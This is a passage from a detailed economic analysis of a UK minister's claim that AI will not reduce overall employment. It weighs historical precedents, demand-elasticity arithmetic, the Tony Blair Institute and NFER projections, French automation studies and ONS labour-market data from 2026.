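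In a statement that IPPR (2026) published on 29 May, Paul Nowak, general secretary of the TUC, said that the industrial revolution, "often casually invoked" to describe what AI might do, "saw fifty years of wage stagnation while profits soared". He was welcoming a report on workers' rights and did not mention Tomlinson, to whom the criticism nonetheless applies. Nowak credited the labour movement with turning the gains towards workers, whereas in Allen's model capital accumulation is enough to do this. The difference matters because, if Nowak is right, workers who wait for the benefits may not get them.

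Crafts disputes the pause itself. Using national income data that historians published after Allen wrote, Crafts found a much smaller gap.

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 1780–1840 | Up 46% | Up 38% |
| Real wages, 1780–1840 | Up 12% | Up 18%, using Allen's own price index |
| Labour's share of national income | About 60% in the late 18th century, about half by the mid-19th | 56% in 1800, 60% in 1860 |
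| Profits' share of national income | 20% in the late 18th century, over 40% by the mid-19th | 17% in 1770, 31% in 1860 |

Allen and Crafts disagree most about labour's share, because they use different price indexes. Allen divided wages by the cost of living, which is the right way to measure what workers could buy. Crafts argues that measuring how the country divided its income requires dividing wages by the prices of what Britain produced. The two indexes diverged because Britain exported a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. On Crafts's measure, workers kept their share, and the rise in profits came at the expense of landowners.

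Crafts's better data weaken the idea that machine owners took the gains from labour, but they still show little gain for workers. On his figures, real wages rose by only about 12% in the fifty years to 1820, and by 1840 they were still well behind output per worker. Other historians estimate larger rises, of 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their estimates. Nowak's "fifty years of wage stagnation" is therefore a fair summary of one respectable reading, and his claim about profits holds on both readings.

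None of this contradicts Tomlinson if he meant only the number of jobs. But in his favourite example, two generations of workers kept their jobs and gained little.

### Weavers, telephone operators and miners

Averages also don't show what happened to people whose trade disappeared. The best-known case is the handloom weavers. Mechanised spinning created a boom in handloom weaving in the late eighteenth century, because it made yarn cheap and plentiful and no machine could yet weave it well. Historians usually estimate that Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the mid-1820s. Then the power loom spread, and by 1850 about 40,000 were left.

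Weavers' earnings had begun to fall earlier, partly because the trade was easy to learn and too many people had entered it. By the 1830s weavers typically earned less than half what they had in 1805. Total employment in Britain grew throughout this period, and cotton factories alone employed around 330,000 people by 1850. But factory owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less, and many older weavers stayed at their looms on shrinking pay. Lancashire's cotton towns grew quickly as factories were built there, and the region prospered during the weavers' decline, which lasted about thirty years, or most of a working life.

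Economists have studied who loses from automation more closely in American telephone exchanges. In 1920 operators connected calls by hand, and this was one of the most common jobs for women in the United States. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this staggered timing to compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not.

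After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by between 50% and 80%. Almost all of them were white, American-born women, and about 2% of the jobs that young women in this group held disappeared at once. Because turnover was high, the loss of openings was greater than the loss of existing jobs, and the change may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the peak age groups.

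Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to be in work. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these cities fell as a result. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This is encouraging evidence for Tomlinson, because these young women were in the same position as the applicants in his hiring example.

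The result is imprecise. The estimated effect on young women's employment rate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66% of the group, so the data cannot quite rule out, at the usual confidence level, that no other jobs replaced them. Losses also seem to have outweighed new openings in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak. The second exception may apply to Britain in 2026, where the OBR thinks firms are hiring little because demand is weak.

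The women who already worked as operators did worse than the ones who came after them. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the next census than operators of the same age in cities that had kept manual exchanges. Operators who stayed in work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and some left the city. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities at the time. A year later 51 had jobs, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many of the women had been unemployed in the meantime and earned less afterwards. A city's labour market could therefore adjust within a decade while its former operators were still worse off.

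The decline of British coal mining hurt mining areas as well as the miners. The industry employed over 200,000 people in the early 1980s, and most of those jobs had gone by the time the government privatised it in 1994. National employment was higher at the end of the 1980s than at the start. But Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University, working with a colleague, found that after two decades, new jobs for men in the coalfields had replaced only about 60% of the coal jobs lost. Recorded unemployment rose less than one would expect, because many former miners went onto sickness benefits and stopped looking for work.

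Pit closures are an imperfect precedent for AI because imports, cheap gas and government policy did more to close the mines than machines did. But the coalfields show how slowly new employers arrive when a town loses its main industry. Autor and colleagues found in a 2024 study that when Chinese imports cut demand for what American occupations produced, new kinds of work also emerged more slowly in those occupations.

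Ministers had already raised this precedent. According to a speech by Nowak that the TUC published, Kendall said in late January that the impact of technology would be like the industrial changes of the 1980s, and promised that the government would not leave communities behind. Nowak gave the speech in February in Blyth, a Northumberland town that he called "scarred by deindustrialisation", and warned against another wave of the same destruction. Kendall's comparison is hard to reconcile with Tomlinson's, or at least it shows that a claim about jobs "overall" leaves out what happens to particular communities.

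### Whether AI is like earlier technologies

The power loom and the telephone switch each did one thing. A mechanical switch could connect calls but not type letters, so displaced operators, and the girls who would have followed them, could become typists. A single AI system can draft a letter, write software, summarise a contract and answer a customer's complaint. If it takes over one kind of office work, it may at the same time be taking over the similar jobs that people would otherwise move into. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that AI could affect a larger share of employment than telephone switching did, but they reasonably add that few specific uses of AI today would affect as many people in one occupation, or do so as abruptly.

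Speed is harder to judge. Crafts found that output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, and that steam power made little difference to productivity until after 1830. The OECD's lowest estimate is that AI alone would add 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. The industrial revolution was therefore slow compared with what the government hopes for from AI. But British productivity grew much faster than this in the decades after the Second World War, when unemployment was very low, so fast growth does not by itself destroy jobs. The greater danger is that a set of related occupations shrinks within a few years, before workers can retrain and young people can choose something else. AI could cause this more easily than the telephone switch did, because a firm can adopt software without rebuilding its premises.

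The forecasting consultancy Oxford Economics argued for continuity two days after Tomlinson's interview. *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) called mass unemployment improbable because AI would have to produce huge productivity gains and do so mainly by replacing workers. Oxford Economics sees plenty of evidence that AI is instead helping people do their jobs better. The consultancy expects that if AI did bring down inflation and leave many people looking for work, central banks would cut interest rates and governments would spend more or tax less. A companion briefing, *AI dystopia isn't just around the corner* (2026), puts the likely productivity gain at around 3% over the next decade and describes job losses attributed to AI as minimal compared with the labour market's normal fluctuations.

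This is a sensible argument against the most frightening scenarios, but it supports Tomlinson less than it seems to. A gain of 3% in ten years is about 0.3% a year, close to the OBR's estimate. If AI's effect is that small, it will not cause mass unemployment, but that will not show that economies always absorb large technologies. The government is meanwhile trying to make the effect larger. The OBR's displacement scenario, in which about half a million more people are unemployed, is also well short of mass unemployment but is still an overall loss of jobs.

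The policy response is a safeguard, but it works best when the problem is too little spending. Lower interest rates do less to help a paralegal whose skills employers no longer want. Rate cuts may also be unavailable. By October 2026, for example, energy prices had pushed British interest rates up. Oxford Economics concedes that AI might automate jobs better than earlier technologies did, which is the main point in dispute.

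The strongest recent case against relying on precedent is in the 2026 paper on new work by Autor and colleagues. They begin with the standard reassurance, which economists have given since the 1890s, that the amount of work is not fixed and that when workers become more productive, people grow richer and buy more, which creates jobs. They point out that this works in full only if labour keeps its share of income. It did for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States labour's share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. If machines can do a growing list of tasks as well as people and more cheaply, firms may not need many workers, even if people's appetite for goods is unlimited.

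In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced on farms. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that trends will continue. The number of working horses in Britain rose during most of the nineteenth century, even as railways spread, because horses still had to carry goods to and from stations. Someone who extrapolated from that trend in 1900 would have wrongly expected horses to have plenty of work in 1950.

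People, unlike horses, can learn new tasks, and Autor and colleagues think this is why demand for labour has held up as well as it has. New work needs expertise that is scarce at first, and until now only people could acquire it. If an AI system can learn a new task sooner than people can train for it, the task may go to a machine from the start, and the reinstatement effect would fail just when displacement was strongest. The evidence on job titles cannot show whether this has begun. Autor and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that automation might also create new tasks for machines, which their data do not capture.

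There is reason to doubt that it will go that far. Autor told MIT, in *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, that in any large new activity "there's always going to be an opportunity for new specialized knowledge". Much new work has also come from demand for personal services, where customers may still prefer a person even if a machine is competent. A drama therapist's job is probably safer than a database administrator's. But nobody has good evidence on whether there would be enough of these jobs for everyone who might need one, or what they would then pay.

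Based on precedent, Tomlinson can reasonably expect total employment to recover eventually, provided that people keep an advantage over machines in enough of the new work. He has no basis for promising a quick recovery. Later entrants to the American labour market found other jobs within about a decade, but British wages lagged for two generations, and the coalfields had still not replaced their lost jobs after twenty years. If AI follows the same pattern, a minister could be right about total employment even if a forty-year-old who loses an office job in 2027 never earns as much again.

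## Whether people one firm does not hire find work elsewhere

Besides citing history, Tomlinson described how the adjustment would work today. He said a firm using AI would hire six or seven people instead of ten, and the others would find "new opportunities". He did not mention that the firm might still hire all ten, which might have helped his case. A firm that needs less labour for the same work has lower costs, so it can cut its prices and win more business. Whether it wins enough to hire all ten depends mostly on how customers respond to the lower prices.

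### The firm's own staff

A hypothetical firm has ten employees, has no costs other than wages, and passes every saving on to its customers. AI lets it produce the same output with 6.5 people, the midpoint of Tomlinson's six or seven. Output per person therefore rises by 54% (10 ÷ 6.5 = 1.54), and the price falls by 35%. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

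A 1% gain in productivity lowers the price by about 1%. Sales rise by the elasticity, but each sale takes 1% less labour, so:

change in employment ≈ (elasticity of demand − 1) × productivity gain

That works for small gains, but for a gain as large as 54%, the exact number of staff is 10 × 1.54^(elasticity − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Output | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6.5 |
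| 0.5 | Up 24% | 8.1 |
| 1 | Up 54% | 10 |
| 1.5 | Up 91% | 12.4 |

Tomlinson's firm looks like the one in the top row. A payroll bureau might be close to it, because its clients need one payslip per employee however little a payslip costs. A software firm might be nearer the bottom, because cheaper code could lead clients to order programs they would not have paid for before.

The assumptions behind these figures are favourable to jobs. If wages are only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by 17.5% instead of 35%, and a firm with an elasticity of 1.5 needs 8.7 people instead of 12.4. The firm would need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep all ten. The firm also has to pay for the AI, and if it has few competitors it may keep the savings as profit.

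On the other hand, Tomlinson was talking about hiring, and a small productivity gain can cut a firm's hiring by a third. If a firm with 100 employees recruits ten people a year to replace those who leave, and a 3.6% productivity gain lets 96.5 people do the same work, it needs to recruit only 6.5. His example is therefore more realistic than a 54% gain makes it sound.

### What customers do with the savings

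Other firms may hire the three people instead. In the top row of the table, customers used to pay the wages of ten people and now pay the wages of 6.5 for the same product. If they spend the 3.5 wages they save on other things that people make at the same wage, that pays for 3.5 jobs elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm keeps 8.1 people and the savings pay for another 1.9 jobs elsewhere. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm grows to 12.4 people, but its customers spend more there and less elsewhere, so other firms lose 2.4 jobs.

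The total is ten every time. This is the simplest form of Tomlinson's argument, and the arithmetic is sound. People find it hard to believe because they can see the three applicants the firm turned away but can't identify the jobs that its customers' savings paid for. In a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) said that past generations who feared running out of work were mistaken because they concentrated on the work machines took over and underestimated or ignored the extra demand machines created for other work.

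In real economies, less of the savings is spent at home. Some of the money goes to the company that supplies the AI, which is probably American, and some goes to shareholders who don't spend it. Customers may spend part of their share on imports. If a third of the savings is lost in these ways, the rest pays for 2.3 jobs instead of 3.5. The loss need not be permanent, because the Bank of England can cut interest rates when spending is weak, which is the remedy Oxford Economics had in mind. Foreigners who earn pounds may also spend them on British exports.

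Studies of industrial robots show that the offset Tomlinson expects can happen, but sometimes doesn't. A review of research, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), cites one estimate that each extra robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs but that local employment did not fall overall, because service firms took on more people. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment even in the industries that bought them, because output grew enough to more than make up for the labour saved. Yet Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment across local labour markets in the United States. The review sensibly warns against applying any of these numbers to other countries or technologies.

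### How long the applicants wait

Even if the money creates exactly 3.5 jobs, somebody has to advertise them and the right people have to find them. Economists have a simple formula for this. Let *s* be the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed each month, and *f* the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. Unemployment settles when as many people are becoming unemployed as are finding work, that is, when *s* × employed = *f* × unemployed. Rearranging this gives:

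unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Suppose 1% of workers become unemployed each month and 20% of unemployed people find work. These are round numbers, not estimates for Britain. Unemployment is then 4.8%, and people look for work for five months on average. If the share finding work each month falls to 17%, with no extra redundancies, unemployment rises to 5.6% and the average search takes nearly six months. In a labour force of about 36 million, that is about 290,000 more unemployed people.

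A fall in *f* from 20% to 17% means that, at first, firms take on 15% fewer unemployed people. This would happen if firms that do about three sevenths of the hiring cut their hiring by 35%, as Tomlinson's firm does, and no other firm hired more. If other firms did hire more, *f* might not fall at all. His claim therefore amounts to a prediction that people looking for work will keep finding it about as quickly as before, which statisticians can check.

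The number of people hired is a worse guide. Once unemployment has risen from 4.8% to 5.6%, hiring 17% of the unemployed means hiring almost as many people as 20% did before. Hiring therefore returns almost to its earlier level while unemployed people still wait longer for a job, and a minister who watched only the hiring figures could easily think the problem had passed.

The formula treats unemployed people as interchangeable and leaves out anyone who gives up looking for work. A graduate with no experience may wait much longer than average for a job, while an experienced engineer finds one within weeks.

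The British labour market was also too weak to absorb more jobseekers easily. In December, three months before the interview, the Resolution Foundation (2025) wrote that unemployment was rising and the country was "lacking jobs as well as jobseekers". Three more applicants make everyone else's search longer in a weak labour market, but they make little difference in one with plenty of vacancies.

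AI could also change *f* directly, by changing how people apply for jobs. In the House of Lords debate of 25 February 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose complained that job seekers were using AI to send applications in bulk and employers were using it to sift them, which had made the market "slow, inefficient and ineffective". The Tony Blair Institute hopes for the opposite, citing research from Norway, where online recruitment shortened the time employers took to fill vacancies by 9% and lowered the settled rate of unemployment by a seventh. In the example above, a fall of that size would take unemployment from 4.8% to 4.1% and would require *f* to rise from 20% to about 23.5%. That rise is slightly larger than the earlier fall from 20% to 17%, so better matching could in principle offset that fall, though nobody yet knows which of the two effects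 is larger.

### The Tony Blair Institute's model

In November 2024, the institute was also among the first to estimate the whole process for Britain. Its researchers started with an American database of nearly 20,000 work tasks in more than 900 occupations. They assessed about 200 tasks themselves, then used these to train a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to estimate how much time AI could save on the rest. The estimated savings ranged from almost nothing for motorcycle mechanics to nearly 60% for telemarketers. Across the British private sector, they came to 23.8% of working time, or the work of about 6 million people.

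Firms can use the saved time to produce more, so that figure is not a forecast of 6 million job losses. In two of its four scenarios, the institute assumed that firms would turn a quarter of the saved time into job cuts, which comes to 1.5 million jobs. It based this assumption on other studies and on how firms have shed staff in past recessions. The researchers spread the 1.5 million losses over several decades, in line with how quickly they expected firms to adopt AI. They thought the scenario they called "tailwind" was the most likely.

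| Scenario | Jobs displaced in total | Displaced per year at the peak | Delay before new tasks appear | Peak rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 1.5 million | About 100,000, around 2040 | 5 years | 340,000 in 2040 |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 137,000, mid-2030s | 3 years | 290,000 in 2035 |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 274,000, mid-2030s | 10 years | 1.5 million around 2040 |
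| Breeze | 800,000 | About 60,000, mid-2040s | 10 years | 400,000 in the late 2040s |

The institute's rounded estimates are that AI will eventually displace between 1 and 3 million jobs, with between 60,000 and 275,000 displaced a year at the peak. It finds this reassuring because about 450,000 people a year were already being made redundant. That comparison is wrong for Tomlinson's example, because his three applicants were not losing jobs they already had.

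The institute gives two reasons for expecting unemployment to come down again. One is that productivity gains lower prices and raise pay, so people spend more. The institute assumes that each 1% rise in productivity increases demand for labour by 0.57% a year later. In the tailwind scenario productivity rises by 8%, which on this assumption would create work for roughly 1.1 million people in a private sector of about 25 million. That is about three quarters of the number displaced.

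The figure of 0.57 comes from a 2019 paper on how employment changes as economies grow. Employment and output rise together whenever firms hire more people, whether or not anyone has become more productive. The link between them is therefore weak evidence that a labour-saving technology will create jobs, and this part of the model is probably too optimistic.

The other reason is that AI will create new products, which people will have to make and sell. The institute says new tasks took about ten years to appear in past waves of technology. It assumes five years in its main scenario because technologies now spread faster. But that only shows that firms adopt new tools sooner. They could also cut jobs sooner without creating new ones any sooner, and then the wait for new jobs would matter more.

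In the table's jet stream and whirlwind scenarios, AI adoption is equally fast and productivity gains are the same, yet unemployment rises five times as much in whirlwind, where firms cut twice as many jobs and new tasks take ten years to appear instead of three. In breeze, Britain adopts AI slowly and gains little from it, and unemployment still rises by more than in tailwind. So the model doesn't support the idea that slow adoption protects jobs, and it doesn't support the idea that fast adoption does either, because the speed of recovery is an assumption.

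The unemployment formula also shows that the number of people who lose their jobs matters much less than how long they take to find others. In the example with *s* at 1% and *f* at 20%, an extra 100,000 redundancies a year raises unemployment by only about 40,000 people, and an extra 274,000 a year raises it by only about 100,000. The institute's peaks of 340,000 and 1.5 million are far higher because it assumes that many displaced workers have to wait years for new work to appear, though it had to guess how long.

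The model is also becoming outdated. The institute left out artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) because experts still thought it was decades away. It expected only 10% of British firms to be using AI effectively by the early 2030s. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) says that leading AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a person four minutes in March 2024, and about half of those that take twelve hours in February 2026. In three of its five scenarios, AI can do at least most of a remote worker's job by around 2029 or 2030. The institute expected AI to add at most 180,000 to unemployment by 2030, but that upper limit now looks less reliable than it did in 2024.

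### Other projections for Britain

The most widely reported projection since then came from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a research charity. Bocock, Scott and Hillary (2025), in *Skills Imperative 2035*, reported that administrative, secretarial, customer service and machine-operating jobs had been disappearing up to three times faster since 2021 than they had projected. If this continued, there would be between one and three million fewer jobs in high-risk occupations by 2035. This estimate includes losses from all causes, such as an ageing population and changes in the economy, and leaves out growth in other occupations.

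NFER's *Up to three million UK jobs at risk over the next decade* (2025) reports that the same researchers expect the total number of jobs to rise. Digital Watch's *Up to 3 million UK jobs at risk from automation by 2035* gives the expected increase as 2.3 million. Research behind a headline about three million lost jobs can therefore be consistent with Tomlinson's claim about the total. But the expected increase, like the OBR's forecast, does not separate AI's effect from other influences on employment.

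The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) has a wider range of scenarios. Roa Powell, who works at the think tank, writes in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, an article for The House magazine, that they run from eight million British jobs lost to none. Powell gives no date for them and does not say whether the eight million figure allows for new jobs. A range that wide is little help in predicting what will happen, and Powell uses it mainly to argue that ministers should not wait for the forecasts to agree.

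| | Method | Horizon | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Time savings for each task, with assumed delays before new work appears | 2050 | Gross displacement and the net rise in unemployment | 0.8 to 3 million displaced; unemployment up by 290,000 to 1.5 million at its peak |
| Bocock and colleagues, 2025 | Recent trends in declining occupations, extended forward | 2035 | Gross losses in those occupations, from all causes | 1 to 3 million fewer jobs, while total jobs rise |
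| IPPR, cited by Powell in 2026 | Scenarios | Not given | Jobs lost, with no mention of new ones | None to 8 million |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Scenarios that officials built with experts, without likelihoods | 2030 | Net outcome, mostly in words | From stable unemployment to recession levels |

None of these is a probabilistic forecast of AI's net effect on British jobs, and neither is the OBR's displacement scenario, which has unemployment at 5.5%. In the Lords debate, the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley referred to estimates of net employment losses "of around 8%", but did not say who had made them, which jobs they covered or over what period. Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not dispute the figure or offer another. He spoke of new roles and of training 10 million workers in AI skills.

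In January, seven weeks before the interview, the UK government published an assessment that listed gaps in what it knew about AI and work. The gaps included how many new jobs AI was creating to offset the ones it displaced, and how quickly workers could move into different roles. Tomlinson's example depends on both, and his own government had said it could not yet measure either, though his prediction could still turn out to be right.

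### Whether the benefits would go abroad

Tomlinson's warning about benefits "flowing to other countries" has better evidence behind it. Some of the best comes from France, where researchers have observed what happens to firms that automate and to their competitors.

In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought industrial robots, but these were mostly large and employed a fifth of the sector's workers. Total hours worked grew by 10.9% more at these firms than at otherwise similar ones. On this evidence alone, robots would seem to create jobs.

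But these firms' competitors lost jobs. A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in its own employment. At the sample's average adoption rate of 20%, the researchers estimated that growth at robot-buying firms raised employment in their industries by 0.7%, while losses at competing firms lowered it by 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%. Growing firms may be more likely to buy robots, and the calculation leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. Even so, it shows that looking only at firms that adopt a technology can be misleading. *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) reports a European Central Bank study of 5,000 firms, which found that companies adopting AI were 4% more likely to hire, but those companies may be taking business and jobs from others.

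A larger study of French manufacturing reached a more positive conclusion. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020) covers many kinds of industrial machinery, not just robots, from 1995 to 2017. To isolate the effect of automation, it follows French firms whose existing foreign machine suppliers had become more productive, which gave the firms a reason to automate that was unrelated to their own prospects. Each 1% increase in a firm's automation raised its employment by about 0.4%, and each 1% increase across an industry raised the industry's employment by about 0.9%. Excluding firms that opened or closed lowers the industry figure to 0.6%, which suggests that new firms provided a good part of the extra jobs.

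Competing firms shrank in this study too, but industry employment rose where French firms faced a lot of competition from imports, because many of the customers they won had been buying from foreign companies. Industries with little foreign competition saw no significant effect on employment. This follows from the elasticity formula. Customers switch readily between a French product and a similar German one, so a French price cut brings in many new sales. If all the competitors are French, a firm that cuts its price mostly takes sales from other French firms, and total sales of the product rise much less.

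A country that refused to adopt AI would put its firms in the position of the French manufacturers whose competitors had bought robots. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues wrote in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* that trying to protect jobs by curbing automation at home "may be self-defeating because of foreign competition". Tomlinson was right about this, at least for industries that compete internationally.

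But these gains depend on being ahead of other countries. A British firm that adopts AI wins foreign customers only if its rivals have been slower, and the rest of the G7 is adopting AI too. If every country adopts at the same pace, none becomes cheaper than the others, and the only gain left is the smaller increase in total sales from lower prices everywhere. Each country can have a good reason to adopt quickly even if all of them together end up with fewer jobs in the industries concerned. This is why Reeves's promise of the fastest adoption in the G7 makes more sense than a promise of fast adoption would, though only one of the seven countries can be the fastest.

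Much of the work that AI can do is also sheltered from foreign competition. A bank or consultancy in London may win clients from New York or Frankfurt, but a council's benefits office, a GP's reception desk or a high-street solicitor has no foreign rivals to win business from. The French results give no reason to expect extra jobs there. Those results are also about factories, and services may respond differently.

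The profits from adopting AI may not stay in Britain either. The companies that stand to gain most "sit largely outside of our tax base", as Powell puts it, since Britain has no equivalent of Google or Anthropic. A British firm that replaces a clerk with an American AI system pays an American company part of what it used to pay the clerk. As more firms do this, more money leaves the country, unless British firms earn enough abroad to offset it.

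The Government Office for Science describes such a future in "Transformation Economy", the fourth of its five scenarios and the one with the highest AI adoption in 2030. Most of the profits still go overseas, unemployment reaches recession levels, and falling wages reduce consumer spending so much that Britain gets almost none of the growth it expected. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work. The scenario is not a prediction, and it leaves out any government response. However, it comes from the government's own scientific advisers, and in it Britain adopts AI as Tomlinson recommended but loses the benefits to other countries.

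In the third scenario, "Augmented Growth", AI is just as capable and almost as widespread, but unemployment stays stable. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, and people still check its work. The outcome for jobs depends less on how much firms use AI than on what they use it for and who owns it.

### Where the openings would be

The Morning Star objected that Tomlinson did not say where the new opportunities would be. This is a little unfair, because no minister could list jobs that do not exist yet. A minister in 1920 could not have told would-be telephone operators where they would be working in 1940. The economy can create openings without anyone planning them. Still, the newspaper found a real weakness in his argument, because the three applicants need jobs that they can do and can get to.

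The projections differ on what those jobs would be. NFER expects most of the growth to be in professional and technical work. Its 2022 projections, as described in its *Time to put Skills front and centre of the growth agenda*, showed growth in engineering, teaching and health, and its 2025 release also mentions science and legal jobs. In England, 12 million people work in declining low- and middle-skilled occupations such as administration, sales and warehousing. Bocock and colleagues accept that earlier upheavals did not cause mass unemployment, but they think this one may be different because fewer and fewer lower-skilled occupations are growing. Someone who would once have moved from one kind of office job to another may now need a degree.

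A degree might not help for long, though. The Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could save more than a quarter of the time people spend on professional work, and nearly 30% in banking and finance, compared with 16% in construction. In "Transformation Economy", most new openings are in work that needs physical presence, skilled hands or human contact, and recruitment of beginners has collapsed in many sectors. In "Augmented Growth", the openings are in the AI industry, in supervising AI, and in places like restaurants and building sites, where better-paid office workers spend their money. For a 21-year-old who failed to get a trainee accountant's job in 2026, this evidence could reasonably support studying law, learning plumbing or waiting tables.

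Even in the two Government Office for Science scenarios where AI progress slows down, displaced workers often accept large pay cuts when they change careers.

Location may be less of a problem than it was for the miners. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* that the French areas that invested most in modern machinery gained jobs and higher wages, so at least some of the new jobs appeared near the firms that had automated. AI also affects offices, which are mostly in cities with a mix of other employers. The institute found only small differences between British regions in how much time AI could save, with the largest savings in London and the south-east. But a town that depends on one big call centre could still have the same problem as a mining village.

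People may also find out too late which jobs to train for. Carsten Jung of IPPR told Vickers that market signals often reach workers after they have had to choose. A shortage of electricians raises their pay, but an 18-year-old who starts training in response will qualify several years later, when the shortage may have ended or moved to another trade. Jung added that anyone who quits a job to retrain loses their whole income, and that people without savings must rely on benefits that are very low by international standards. Many workers will therefore stay in a declining occupation until they lose their jobs, and only then look for the openings Tomlinson had in mind.

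## What UK employment data show so far

Eight months after Tomlinson's interview, unemployment is lower than it was in March, and the official household survey shows more people in work. However, tax records show employers' payrolls shrinking, and apart from during the pandemic, vacancies are at their lowest since 2014. It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed, because several other things discouraged hiring in the same years.

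### The totals since March

The ONS published its latest figures on 17 November 2026. It estimated that 4.6% of the labour force was unemployed in July to September and that 34.625 million people were in work, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Jobs Data Show Lower Unemployment and Fewer Payroll Employees* (2026). Unemployment was 5.0% in January to March, the quarter in which Tomlinson spoke, according to Lancaster University's *Youth unemployment rises to highest level in more than a decade* (2026). In March the OBR had expected unemployment to peak at 5⅓% during 2026.

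| | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% (January–March) | 4.6% (July–September) |
| People in work | 34.47 million (April–June) | 34.63 million (July–September) |
| Employment rate, ages 16–64 | 75.1% (April–June) | 75.4% (July–September) |
| Employees on payrolls | 30.3 million (January) | 30.2 million (October) |
| Vacancies | 718,000 (January–March) | 690,000 (August–October) |
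| Aged 16–24 and not in work, education or training | 1,012,000 (January–March) | 959,000 (July–September) |

The employment rates are from Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, and the January payroll figure is from CBI's *Labour market update February 2026* (2026). The first three rows rest on the ONS's household survey, and part of the latest improvement comes from a change in who was surveyed rather than from people finding jobs. The ONS regularly replaces some of the people in its sample. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) explains that this time the people who left were less likely to have jobs than the people who joined.

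Payroll figures, which come from tax records, show a different trend from the survey. They cover every employee on a payroll but leave out most self-employed people. Between May–July 2025 and the same months of 2026, the number of employees rose by 111,000 in the survey but fell by 84,000 in the tax records, according to the September bulletin from the ONS (2026). The ONS considers the tax records the more reliable count of employees. It has been improving the survey since January 2024 and now gets more responses from people with jobs, so some of the growth in the survey comes from better measurement. In the tax records, the number of employees has generally been falling for two years.

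Early payroll estimates are also uncertain. In September, the ONS estimated that payrolls had shrunk by 145,000 in the year to August. A month later, it reduced the estimate to 111,000. The 34,000 fall it reported for October alone may change in the same way.

A third official series counts jobs rather than people, so it is the closest match to Tomlinson's "total number of jobs". It stood at 36.7 million in June 2026, 60,000 more than a year earlier but 48,000 fewer than in March, when Tomlinson spoke. The ONS checks this series once a year against a larger survey of businesses, and has revised it down in recent years. The next check is due in December.

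All these changes are smaller than 0.5 per cent. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October, described the labour market as "broadly flat in 2026", which seems right.

Figures like these can test only the two simplest meanings of "overall". If Tomlinson meant that more people would be in work than before, the household survey shows a rise but payroll data show a slight fall. If he meant that the employment rate would not fall, it has risen by 0.3 percentage points, according to a survey with known problems. National totals cannot yet show whether unemployment will settle at a higher rate, and they can never show on their own whether AI has left Britain with fewer jobs.

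Job losses on the scale of the OBR's displacement scenario could easily go unnoticed in the employment totals. The scenario has half a million more people unemployed by 2030, or roughly 125,000 a year if the losses build up evenly from 2026. Of the survey and the tax records, one showed the number of employees rising over a single year and the other showed it falling, a difference of 195,000. A minister could therefore correctly say that AI's effect was not visible in the employment figures even if the scenario had already begun.

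The totals can rule out much larger losses, such as the 8% that Lord Pitkeathley mentioned in the House of Lords. With 34.6 million people still in work, a nationwide loss of 8% would mean that about three million jobs had already gone. Only about 1.7 million people in Britain are unemployed, and the share of working-age adults neither working nor looking for work has fallen slightly over the past year. The 8% must therefore refer to particular firms or to the future.

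### Young people and first jobs

There are 690,000 vacancies and about 2.4 unemployed people for each one. A shortage of openings does little immediate harm to people who want to keep their current jobs, but it is a serious problem for anyone looking for a first job.

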